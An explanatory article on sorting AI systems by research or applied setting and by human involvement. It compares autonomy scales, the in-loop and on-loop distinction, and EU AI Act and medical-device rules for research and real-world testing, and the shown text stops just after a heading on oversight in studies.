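# Classifying AI systems by research or applied setting and by human involvement, and the oversight each class needs

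## What does it mean to sort AI systems by setting and by human involvement?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ widely in what they can do and how much damage they can cause, so many laws and company policies set different rules for different systems. Many of these rules depend partly on a system's setting and on human involvement. Setting means whether people are still researching the system or already putting it to practical use. Human involvement means whether a person must act before the system's output takes effect.

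A system is in a research setting while people develop, test or study it and do not yet rely on its outputs for real decisions or services. It is in an applied setting once its outputs affect real people, property or services as part of ordinary activity. A system has a human in the loop if it cannot produce its effect until a person acts, for example by approving an output. It operates autonomously if its actions take effect without a person approving each one. Together, the two distinctions give four classes.

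| | A person must act first | The system acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Research setting** | Research with a human in the loop | Autonomous research |
| **Applied setting** | Applied use with a human in the loop | Autonomous applied use |

No canonical source defines the full grid of setting and human involvement, and laws mostly make the two distinctions separately. Both appear in the 2022 framework for classifying AI systems from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its member states on economic policy. The framework separates AI "in the lab" (before deployment) from AI "in the field" (after deployment), and it lists "action autonomy" among the characteristics of a system's tasks and outputs.

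### Why classify at all

A single rule for every AI system would be either too strict for harmless systems or too lenient for dangerous ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on AI that carries out scientific work, contrasts software that summarises papers with a system that can order materials and control biological or chemical experiments. Safeguards that suit the second would be excessive for the first. The paper also recommends giving a system more autonomy only after it has proved reliable with less, which requires knowing how much autonomy it has now.

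Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, call the two failures overinclusion and underinclusion. They reviewed how organisations decide which of their systems AI rules should cover, and report that many organisations cannot list the AI systems they develop or use. Overinclusion costs money, and they cite an estimate by the Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the European Union's AI Act, as first proposed, would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. They doubt that anyone can say how exact the figure is.

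*Towards Adaptive Categories* (2025) grants that categories brought clarity when AI systems were narrow and predictable, but argues that rigid ones force useful systems into classes that do not fit them. It also argues that risk comes from the context in which a system is deployed, not from the system itself. If that is right, we should classify each use of a system separately, and one piece of software may belong to several classes.

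### In, on and out of the loop

Autonomous operation covers two different arrangements. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can stop, change or reverse its actions. With a human out of the loop, no one approves or routinely watches individual actions.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person "in the loop" from a person "on the loop" by their causal role. The process yields no output without the contribution of a person in the loop, whereas it runs to its end unless a person on the loop steps in. Baum and Laux illustrate this with two neighbouring steps on an established scale of automation. At the lower step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the higher step, it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. If the human is absent, the system therefore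 acts only at the higher step.

A mandatory sign-off therefore puts a person in the loop, even if that person approves every file unread. Baum and Laux accept this consequence, and they separate the person's causal position from whether the person can use it well. "Meaningful human involvement" concerns the latter and means review by a person with the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome.

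The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is less sharp. Baum and Laux count someone who reads a system's logs once a week as on the loop, since that person can still change how the system behaves in future. But the weekly reader can't alter decisions that have already taken effect, and the definition above puts the human out of the loop if nobody watches individual actions as they happen. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, define the terms by frequency instead. A person in the loop influences most or all of the system's decisions, and a person out of the loop rarely or never monitors it. Someone who decides nine cases in ten is therefore in the loop by their definition, although under the causal definition the tenth case is autonomous and needs a separate label.

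Each of these labels also depends on which process is meant. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article by a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, including steering and choosing to switch the cruise control on, the driver is in the loop. If the process is only managing speed and distance, the same driver in the same car is monitoring it and is on the loop. DiNapoli concludes that the US Department of Defense should give up the vocabulary altogether. Baum and Laux draw a milder conclusion from a similar case, a vehicle that asks before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. They apply the labels to each decision separately, which makes the terms usable for sorting, provided that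 whoever uses them names the decision first.

### Where the phrase comes from

The loop in "human in the loop" was at first a feedback loop in control engineering, in which sensors measure the state of a machine, a controller calculates a correction and actuators apply it. Pedelty (1965) made an early use of the phrase in *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, written for NASA. Pedelty divided control systems into those with and those without "a human in the loop", and described automation as a procedure that engineers repeat. They get a system working with a human in the loop, establish what the human does to control it, and design machinery that does the same. If the machinery is precise and reliable enough, they may remove the human. Pedelty's example was an aircraft autopilot, which keeps the aircraft stable while the pilot plans the flight and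 avoids storms and other aircraft. In this account, the human is a part that engineers have not yet managed to replace. The account doesn't include the idea, which later rules attach to the phrase, that the human is a safeguard.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces today's use of "in the loop" to aviation, weapons and machine learning, where the person in the loop had different jobs. In aviation, the person is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. Writers on aviation and automation also worried about what that operator knew. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that 1990s research on poor "out-of-the-loop" performance was chiefly about operators who had lost track of the situation. The paper calls this an information loop, as opposed to a control loop. A pilot with full authority to act could still be out of the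 information loop.

In the debate on weapons, the human's role is to authorise the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by whether they attack only on a human command, attack under the oversight of an operator who can override them, or attack with no human input at all. These definitions are close to the general ones given above, but the report added that a human on the loop is in effect out of the loop if supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. Official terms do not always match these definitions. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), the US directive on such weapons uses "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons, the same broad sense that "autonomous" has in the grid.

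The phrase has a third meaning in machine learning, where the human in the loop may be an annotator who repeatedly labels the examples for which the system's predictions are least certain. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a real loop, since the labels feed back into the model, but they stress that nobody designed it to provide oversight. They suspect that much talk of humans in the loop exploits this confusion, and call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They advise asking whether the human is involved while the system learns or while it decides. The grid counts only involvement in decisions, so a doctor who labelled scans to train a tool is not in the loop when the tool later reads a new scan.

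### One tool in four classes

Baum and Laux mention breast cancer screening in which an AI system flags likely abnormalities on mammograms (breast X-rays) and a radiologist reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides on follow-up tests. A hypothetical tool like this can move through all four classes without changes to its software.

At first a hospital tests the tool while radiologists make every decision, which is research with a human in the loop. If the radiologists decide before seeing the tool's output, it can hardly hurt a patient, although a leak of the scans would. If they see the output first, a wrong flag might sway one of them and harm a patient in the study. The radiologist reading the scan can catch an error before it reaches the patient, and the researchers can stop the study.

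The hospital then runs a trial in which the tool clears scans it classifies as normal and passes the rest to radiologists. For the scans it clears, this is autonomous research. If the tool misses a tumour, the participant is wrongly told that the scan is normal, and no one is there to correct the error unless someone monitors the cleared scans and can call patients back. The investigators can compare results as they come in and halt the trial, but that protects later participants better than earlier ones. The trial also doesn't fit neatly into the definition of a research setting, because participants rely on the result. The case for calling it research is that it has a research purpose and the hospital hasn't adopted the tool for ordinary care. Legal systems differ on whether that is enough.

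Suppose the trial goes well and the tool enters routine care as an adviser, with a radiologist signing every report. This is applied use with a human in the loop. A radiologist can overrule the tool for each patient, as in the first study. But the people at risk are now all the patients of every hospital that buys it. They did not volunteer for an experiment, and routine use has no planned end date when someone must review the results. A radiologist with a long queue may also rely on the tool more than a colleague in a study would.

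Finally, the tool issues routine reports alone, which is autonomous applied use. Patients can be harmed by missed disease, needless follow-up, or treatment based on a wrong report. Nobody can stop a report before it goes out. Afterwards, a family doctor might notice that it does not fit the patient's symptoms, and the hospital or the manufacturer can switch the tool off once a pattern of errors is found. The human is on the loop if the hospital assigns someone to monitor the reports and withdraw bad ones, and out of the loop otherwise.

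Human involvement determines whether anyone can catch an individual error before it takes effect. Setting affects how many people an error can reach, whether they agreed to the risk, and whether someone is collecting the evidence that would justify stopping the system's use. Autonomous research is therefore not simply a milder form of autonomous use, and a missed tumour does the same harm to a trial participant as to a patient in routine care.

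### A small table of a familiar kind

Mökander and colleagues found that existing classifications follow one of three models, or a mixture of them. The Switch is a yes-or-no test of whether a system falls under the rules. Their example is a definition from the IEEE, an engineering standards body, based on whether a system acts with some autonomy and adapts to its context. The Ladder ranks uses by risk. In 2018 the German Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body, proposed a ladder with five levels, from no special measures for harmless applications to a complete or partial ban for those with an untenable potential for harm. The Matrix describes a system along several dimensions at once. For example, the OECD framework covers people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output.

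To compare the models, Mökander and colleagues set out three criteria:

- A classification should be fit for purpose, meaning neither over- nor underinclusive.
- It should be simple and clear enough for people without expert knowledge to apply with little effort.
- It should be stable over time, and so should not rest on technical features that will soon be obsolete.

No model does well on all of them. The Switch is simple but coarse. The Ladder tracks what matters and stays useful over time, but someone has to assess the risk of each use in advance, and managers under pressure to cut costs have reasons to rate that risk low. The Matrix gives the most information, but it takes a lot of work and its categories become outdated as the technology changes.

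The four-class grid is a small Matrix, with two dimensions and two values on each. In principle, that makes it nearly as simple to use as a Switch, and researchers have tested whether different people give the same answers. It should also be fairly stable, because it classifies systems by what people do with them, not by how they work. Its weak point is fitness for purpose, because it leaves out the severity of harm. Mökander and colleagues observe that a hospital's administrative time-tracking software isn't necessarily critical just because healthcare is a critical sector. If that software runs by itself, it belongs in the same class as a tool that issues scan reports with no radiologist. Anyone who writes rules for that class therefore also has to consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, as in a Ladder. Combining models in this way is common. The version of the proposed AI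 Act that Mökander and colleagues examined used a Switch to decide what counted as an AI system, then a Ladder to decide which systems needed extra oversight.

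## How is the degree of autonomy graded?

On autonomy, the grid only distinguishes systems that wait for a person from systems that don't. Engineers have usually preferred scales with more steps. Such scales date back to factory automation in the 1950s, according to Porter, Calinescu and colleagues in *INSYTE*, a University of York framework for classifying AI systems. The main scales grade different things, such as how far a computer narrows a decision, who monitors it, or what an organisation permits. Two systems at "level 3" on different scales may therefore have little in common.

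### Ten levels for undersea robots

The most influential scale appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their robot arms. Murky water and delayed signals made this work hard for human operators, but computers of the time could not do it alone, so researchers looked for ways to share the work between people and computers. In one system being developed at MIT, an operator could record a few positions of a robot arm and press a button, and the computer would then unscrew a nut and drop it in a box.

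Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the ten levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
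| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the human |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

The steps between levels change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the computer leaves the human fewer options to consider. At level 6, the human can no longer block an action by doing nothing, as they could at level 5. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts in every case, and higher levels only reduce how much the human knows about its actions. The numbers therefore rank systems, but the size of a move from 5 to 6 can't be compared with the size of a move from 8 to 9.

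*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) recounts that earlier work had mostly assigned each task either to a human or to a machine. Researchers studied the intermediate levels of such scales as a way to keep operators involved, so that they would not lose track of the situation.

### Four functions, graded separately

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each one to a different degree. When a radiologist signs every report from the breast-screening tool described earlier, the tool does much of the analysis, but a human still decides and acts. When the tool issues reports alone, it also decides and acts, while its analysis stays the same. A single autonomy score would be higher in the second case but would not show which functions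 had been automated further.

The model was a guide for designers, whom Parasuraman and colleagues advised to judge a proposed combination first by its effects on the human operator: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers should then consider the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. The level of automation is thus a design choice, and automating as much as is technically possible may be a poor one.

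Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, agreed that such models, which are based on human information processing, may not describe what operators do in complex systems. This objection matters to a designer who wants to predict an operator's workload. It matters less to someone classifying systems, who can still use the four functions to record which parts of the task the computer performs.

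### Who must watch the road

Carmakers and regulators commonly use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sets it out in its standard J3016.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
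| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | The system, but the driver must take over when it asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | The system |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | The system |

The main break comes between levels 2 and 3, where the duty to watch passes from the driver to the car. Under the grid, however, a Level 2 car already operates autonomously when it steers and brakes, with the driver on the loop, because it acts without waiting for approval and the driver can correct it. Under the SAE standard, the human is still driving. Neither a Level 4 shuttle that follows one route nor a Level 5 car needs a driver, and the two differ only in where they can go.

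Porter and colleagues use the SAE levels to show the problems with single scales. Carmakers have begun using the terms "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because it is unclear what Level 3 requires. A Level 3 car relies on a human to take over, but a Level 3 ship, on one maritime scale, does not. A system with a low level can also be risky, since it needs constant supervision but may operate in a fast-changing environment where that is difficult.

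Porter and colleagues' own framework has eight dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Two describe the system's design: how far its developers left its behaviour unspecified, and how well it adapts to change. Two cover the range and complexity of its tasks, and two cover the variety and pace of change in its surroundings. The last two are independence from intervention and independence from oversight. They are separate because a system may need little help and still need frequent monitoring, for example because a law requires it. At level 0 for oversight, humans monitor the system continuously, and at level 5 they examine its records only after an accident or incident.

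The framework rates a system on eight dimensions with six levels each and plots the resulting profile on a radar chart. This allows 6⁸ profiles, or about 1.7 million, so the framework can separate systems that a single scale would group together. But it gives no overall ranking because it gives no dimension priority over the others. Anyone who wants to require more oversight above some threshold must first decide which dimensions count. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the framework in two rounds, and all nine in the second round found the process manageable. This suggests that the framework is easy to use, but it doesn't show that different people would rate the same system alike.

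### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser or a code runner. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. It assigns example products to levels based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

| Level and user's role | Who plans and works | What the user can do | Examples |
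|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | Invoke the agent or approve its actions | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2, collaborator | Both plan and work | Edit the agent's work or take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3, consultant | The agent does most of both, and asks for expertise and preferences | Give feedback and request changes, but perhaps not take over | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot's agent |
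| 4, approver | The agent does both, and stops only when stuck or before consequential actions | Approve, reject or supply missing items such as passwords | Devin, SWE-agent |
| 5, observer | The agent does everything | Read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that is asked at every level of autonomy to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent's model, tools and the computer it runs on stay the same.

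At level 1 the user does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 2 the user might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis. At level 3 the agent writes a plan and revises it when the user objects. At level 4 it shows the user its plan for information only, then interrupts to ask for a login or to confirm the report's format. At level 5 it delivers a finished report. Only the user's role changes between levels, so the agent's capability alone does not determine its level.

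They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes calculations all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, instead defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. By that definition, adding an approval button does not make a capable agent less autonomous. Feng and colleagues' definition suits the grid better because the grid depends on whether a person must act, regardless of what the agent could do alone.

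However, the test that Feng and colleagues propose for finding an agent's level does depend on capability. Its results could support certificates of an agent's maximum autonomy. Evaluators first run the agent with no help, and if it meets a set success rate, it is at level 5. If it fails, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. A bad agent that never asks for anything would fail the first run and receive a lower level, although its users would experience it as fully autonomous. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which can differ from how much user involvement its developers require.

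These levels also differ from the grid because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A level 1 agent that waits for a second agent's approval may therefore have no human in the loop.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil proposed two scales instead of one. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need approval for it.

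The capability scale runs from C1 to C5. A C1 model returns a result when called, a C2 system gives advice, a C3 system completes tasks that humans define, a C4 system plans and carries out open-ended work from a goal, and a C5 system can run an entire operation. The permission scale runs from A1 to A5. At A1, a human is "hands on" and invokes the agent for each small task. An A2 agent only makes recommendations, an A3 agent acts under supervision, an A4 agent pursues a goal within limits that humans set beforehand, and an A5 agent has delegated authority to make and execute decisions within a policy.

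Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which determines the highest permission level it can have. They then consider the possible harm, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. If the risk is unacceptable, they lower the permission level. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation should redesign the application before using it.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, diagnoses the cause and can start a job to repair them. They rate its capability C4 but allow it only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems rely on. The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. They rate its capability C3 but allow it only A2, where it advises and humans act, because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo. The cases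 show how reviewers can apply the procedure, but they don't test whether it prevents accidents.

A low permission level restrains an agent only if something enforces it. In the drilling-data system, software limits how many times the agent can repeat a loop, passes the user's identity to each tool, and keeps a record that nobody can alter.

The ceiling is harder to defend. A simple spam filter is a pattern-recognition model, which would make it C1 and restrict it to A1, but spam filters sort mail without anyone invoking them. Zheng and colleagues grant that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope. Capability and permission are more independent than their ceiling suggests, and a weak system with few restrictions can still do damage.

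### A gate or a switch

All these scales rank human involvement from more to less. Baum and Laux object that such a ranking hides a difference in kind between being in the loop and being on it. They compare a person in the loop to a gate that the process must pass through, and a person on the loop to a switch that can redirect it.

On the ten-level scale, levels 5 and 6 differ in kind, although they are numbered as if they were one ordinary step apart. At level 5 a person must approve an action before the computer takes it, while at level 6 a person can only veto it. A longer veto window makes level 6 safer but not equivalent to level 5, because the computer still acts if nobody responds.

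A supervisor and a gate can look identical in a single case. If a supervisor stops an autonomous process and changes its result, that result would not have occurred without the supervisor, just as with a gate. Baum and Laux distinguish the two roles by the cases in which the supervisor does nothing and the process runs anyway.

They do recognise differences within the corrective role. A person may intervene while the system operates, review its work afterwards, or set limits beforehand and revise them later. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's work afterwards. Each week the tutors read records of its conversations with students and gave feedback on at least five of them. Like the weekly log reader described earlier, they could not stop a bad answer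 from reaching a student, and their feedback changed the assistant only once.

A difference of kind also does not show which arrangement is safer. Baum and Laux accept that a well-prepared supervisor with a switch may protect people better than someone who approves everything. Requiring approval can also be dangerous when inaction is the hazard. A car that needed approval before emergency braking would often hit the obstacle. Baum and Laux present their distinction as a complement to the scales, which seems right because whether the process needs a person is a yes-or-no question, while the person's time, information and attention vary by degree in both arrangements.

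### One coding agent on every scale

A developer describes a software bug to a hypothetical agent, which reads the code, plans a repair, edits a separate copy of the program and runs tests, all without asking. The developer can check on the agent and stop it at any time. When the tests pass, the agent asks for approval to merge the repair into the main version of the program. The table gives one reasonable placement of the agent on each scale.

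| Scale | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 7 for edits, level 5 for merging | It edits and then reports, but merges only after approval |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High for gathering and analysis, mixed for deciding and acting | The developer has the final word only on merging |
| SAE, by analogy | Level 3 | The developer need not watch but must respond when the agent asks |
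| Porter and colleagues | About 2 for intervention, 3 for oversight | The developer steps in occasionally and assesses each finished task |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | The user is an approver |
| Zheng and colleagues | C4 for capability, A3 for permission | It can plan from a goal, but works under supervision |
| Baum and Laux | In the loop for merging, on the loop for edits | Only merging needs the developer |

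Approval is halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's scale but near the top of Feng and colleagues' newer one, because the older scale grades a single action and the newer one grades the whole job. An "approver" on the newer scale approves a few consequential steps, while the agent may take hundreds of others without approval. Anyone told that a product has a human approver should therefore ask which actions need approval.

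If the developer changes one setting so that the agent merges its repairs as soon as the tests pass, merging moves from level 5 to level 7 on the ten-level scale, and the developer is no longer in the loop for any step. The agent's capability remains C4, and its permission level might stay at A3, which covers reversible actions without approval. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository, which stores earlier versions of the code, as reversible. A company that required extra checks only above A3 would not notice that the approval step had been removed.

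The altered agent falls between levels 4 and 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It no longer seeks the approval that level 4 requires for a consequential action, but the developer can still give it instructions, which level 5 rules out.

Whether the lost approval matters depends on what merging does. If the main version stays inside the company until the next release, a colleague can easily restore the old code. If every merge goes straight to customers, restoring the code won't recover data that a faulty repair has already deleted. The merge then counts as irreversible, and the agent needs A4.

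### What a yes-or-no line keeps and loses

The grid's line captures whether the action would go ahead if nobody responded, the one fact that the permission scale missed in this example. An inspector can often establish this from the agent's settings and access rights, without judging how clever the agent is. Unlike "level 3", the answer means the same thing for a car, a ship and a coding agent.

But the line leaves out what happens before the approval. A doctor who sees every possible diagnosis (level 2 on the older scale) and a doctor who sees only the one the computer suggests (level 4) are both in the loop. Baum and Laux add the case of a surgeon operating through an augmented-reality display that marks tissue boundaries and areas of risk. The operation cannot proceed without the surgeon, but the surgeon could not form the same judgement without the display, and so is less able to check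 the display independently.

The autonomous side of the line includes both a system that gives people an hour to veto an action and one that never reports what it did. Separating on-the-loop from out-of-the-loop arrangements captures part of this difference, but not how long people have to veto an action.

For agents, the line also omits how much work one approval covers. One coding agent might ask for approval before every command, while another might work all day and ask once. Both have a human in the loop for the merge, but the second agent's developer has a day's work to check before deciding whether to approve it.

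## Where does research end and applied use begin?

No single legal test separates research from applied settings. Regulators and ethics boards look at the purpose of an activity, whether a system has been released to users, or whether real people are exposed to its effects. Under all three tests, a laboratory prototype is research and a product on sale is in applied use, but the tests can give different results for a system that researchers are studying in a working hospital.

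The label "research" also has opposite effects in different areas of law. Research ethics rules subject research to extra scrutiny, such as review by an ethics board, while product laws such as the EU's AI Act subject it to less. Research ethics rules protect people who take on risks so that others can learn something, whereas product law protects a product's users and the people it affects.

### Purpose

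The purpose test comes from medicine. Its classic statement is in the Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979 (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*). The commission defined practice as an intervention meant solely to help a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to generalisable knowledge.

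By this test, novelty does not make something research. A doctor who tries an untested procedure to help one patient is practising medicine, although the commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied early. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this approach a segregation model because it treats research and practice as conceptually exclusive. But the two often happen together, as when doctors treat patients to evaluate a therapy. In such cases, the commission said that any element of research in an activity should trigger review.

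The Common Rule, a regulation that many US federal agencies apply to the research they conduct or fund, similarly defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Its human subjects include people whose identifiable private information researchers use, even if the researchers never meet them. Running a model on identifiable patient records can therefore be research on human subjects even when nobody's treatment changes. But if a hospital only wants to know whether the model works on its own wards, it can often classify the same work as quality improvement, which the Common Rule does not cover.

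### Release and exposure

The AI Act mainly treats release as the point where applied use begins. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act as amended in July 2026, contains the two key definitions. "Placing on the market" is the first commercial supply of a system or general-purpose model in the EU, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" is the supply of a system for first use by a customer, or for the developer's own use, for its intended purpose. A hospital that builds a tool and starts treating its own patients with it has therefore put the tool into service, even if it sells nothing. It is harder to say whether these definitions cover AI companies that use their own unreleased models internally.

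An exposure test classifies a system by whether it can affect real people. The grid's definition of a research setting is closest to this test because it depends on whether anyone relies on the outputs for real decisions. The AI Act also uses exposure, but to limit one of its research exemptions.

Suppose that a hospital in a country with all three tests builds a model that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate.

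| Stage | Purpose | Release | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model runs unseen while the hospital decides whether to adopt it | Not research, if the hospital only wants to improve its own care | Research, because the model is not in service | Research, because nobody acts on the predictions |
| Nurses on randomly chosen wards see alerts, and the hospital plans to publish the results | Research | Research only if the hospital meets the conditions for real-world tests | Applied, because alerts change patients' care |
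| Nurses on every ward see alerts as part of routine care | Practice | In service | Applied |

The tests agree only on the last stage. Under the purpose test, the hospital could go without ethics review at the first stage, while a university team that ran the same model on the same records to write a paper would need one. At the second stage, the purpose test groups a trial that can harm patients with research that cannot. The exposure test tracks the risk to patients better, but it can't distinguish a randomised trial, which has consenting participants and a plan for learning from mistakes, from a careless rollout, which has neither. A regulator therefore needs to know both the purpose of the work and whether patients are exposed to the system.

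### Two exemptions in the AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's rules on testing but not its two research exemptions.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, including their output, if they were developed specifically for scientific research and development and put into service for that sole purpose. A model built only to help chemists predict how molecules react would qualify, and would stay exempt while laboratories used it. A scientist's use of a general chatbot does not make it exempt, because it was not developed specifically for research. A model that a hospital uses both to study and to treat sepsis does not qualify either, because research is not its only purpose.

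Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development activities before an AI system or model goes on the market or into service, even if the motive is entirely commercial. A company can train a hiring tool on old job applications and test it in-house under this exemption, although it must still obey other EU law, including data protection law. The exemption applies to the activity rather than the system, so it ends on release. It never covers testing in real-world conditions.

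For high-risk systems, Article 2(8) largely postpones some duties rather than removing them. The Act requires developers to build these systems with training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria. A company that ignores those criteria during exempt development may be unable to release the system lawfully.

Only Article 2(8) says that its exemption does not cover real-world testing. Scientists could therefore argue that a system built solely for research remains exempt when they use it in the field. The argument would be weak if the system also advised doctors on how to treat patients, because research would no longer be its sole purpose. Lawyers also disagree about models that access external computer systems during testing, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, but that dispute is mostly about autonomous agents.

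### Testing on real people

The AI Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Such a test does not count as release if it meets all the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60. A test that doesn't meet them is not protected in this way, even if the company calls it a pilot.

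Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer works on a new system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a public authority. The plan can include tests on real people. Developers remain liable for damage to others, but authorities can't fine them for breaking the Act if they follow the plan and act on official guidance in good faith. The authority can suspend testing if nobody can reduce a serious risk. Each EU country must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required.

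Under Article 58, applicants must get a decision within three months, and small companies normally pay nothing. Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes if they are developing systems in the public interest in areas such as health or transport. They must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards, and the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used.

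Article 60 of the AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real world testing provision*.

- The developer submits a test plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval.
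- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The developer can extend it by another six months after notifying the authority and explaining why.
- Participants give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without a reason and ask the developer to delete their data.
- Qualified people with the necessary training and authority oversee the test.
- People can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

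Police tests can proceed without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved. In all tests, the developer must report serious incidents and either reduce the danger at once or suspend the test. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. Tacit approval is the weak point, because an understaffed authority could let a test begin without reading the plan.

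Article 61 specifies what participants must learn before they consent, including the purpose and expected length of the test, their right to leave, and how to ask for an output to be reversed or disregarded. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each output during a test, so a test can count as autonomous in the grid, but its effects must be reversible. A hospital can withdraw a mistaken appointment letter, but if the system wrongly reported a scan as normal, correcting the report would not restore the months the patient lost.

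Until July 2026, Article 60 covered only the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and policing. The European Union then extended it to AI in several kinds of regulated product, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including aircraft, under national frameworks that they must first report to the European Commission.

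### Unapproved medical devices

The AI Act leaves developers free to experiment and adds conditions when they test outside the laboratory. Medical-device law starts from the opposite presumption, generally keeping unapproved devices away from patients except in studies.

In the United States, a company that wants to try a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not authorised must normally follow the rules on investigational devices. If the device poses a significant risk, both the FDA and an ethics board must approve the study. For other devices, the ethics board's approval is usually enough, but the company must still obtain consent, monitor the study and label the device as investigational. In both cases, the company may not advertise the device as safe or effective, or charge more than it needs to recover its costs. Similarly, the EU's Medical Device Regulation lets manufacturers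 supply a device without the usual CE mark for a clinical investigation that follows the regulation's rules, and this does not count as making the device available on the market.

Under these regimes, doctors can use a device, and it can influence treatment, even though it does not legally count as a product in use. The study rules cover such devices. The extended Article 60 applies without prejudice to existing law on testing these products, so a hospital that tests diagnostic AI may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

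It can be unclear whether a piece of software is a medical device. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, US studies in which a model runs on live data but clinicians don't see its outputs typically qualify for expedited ethics review, which one or a few board members can carry out without the full board. The board must still formally determine whether the model is a device, and if it is, further duties apply.

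### Oversight when a person makes every decision

A study in which clinicians make every decision ordinarily has four protections: ethics review, consent, data protection and a protocol.

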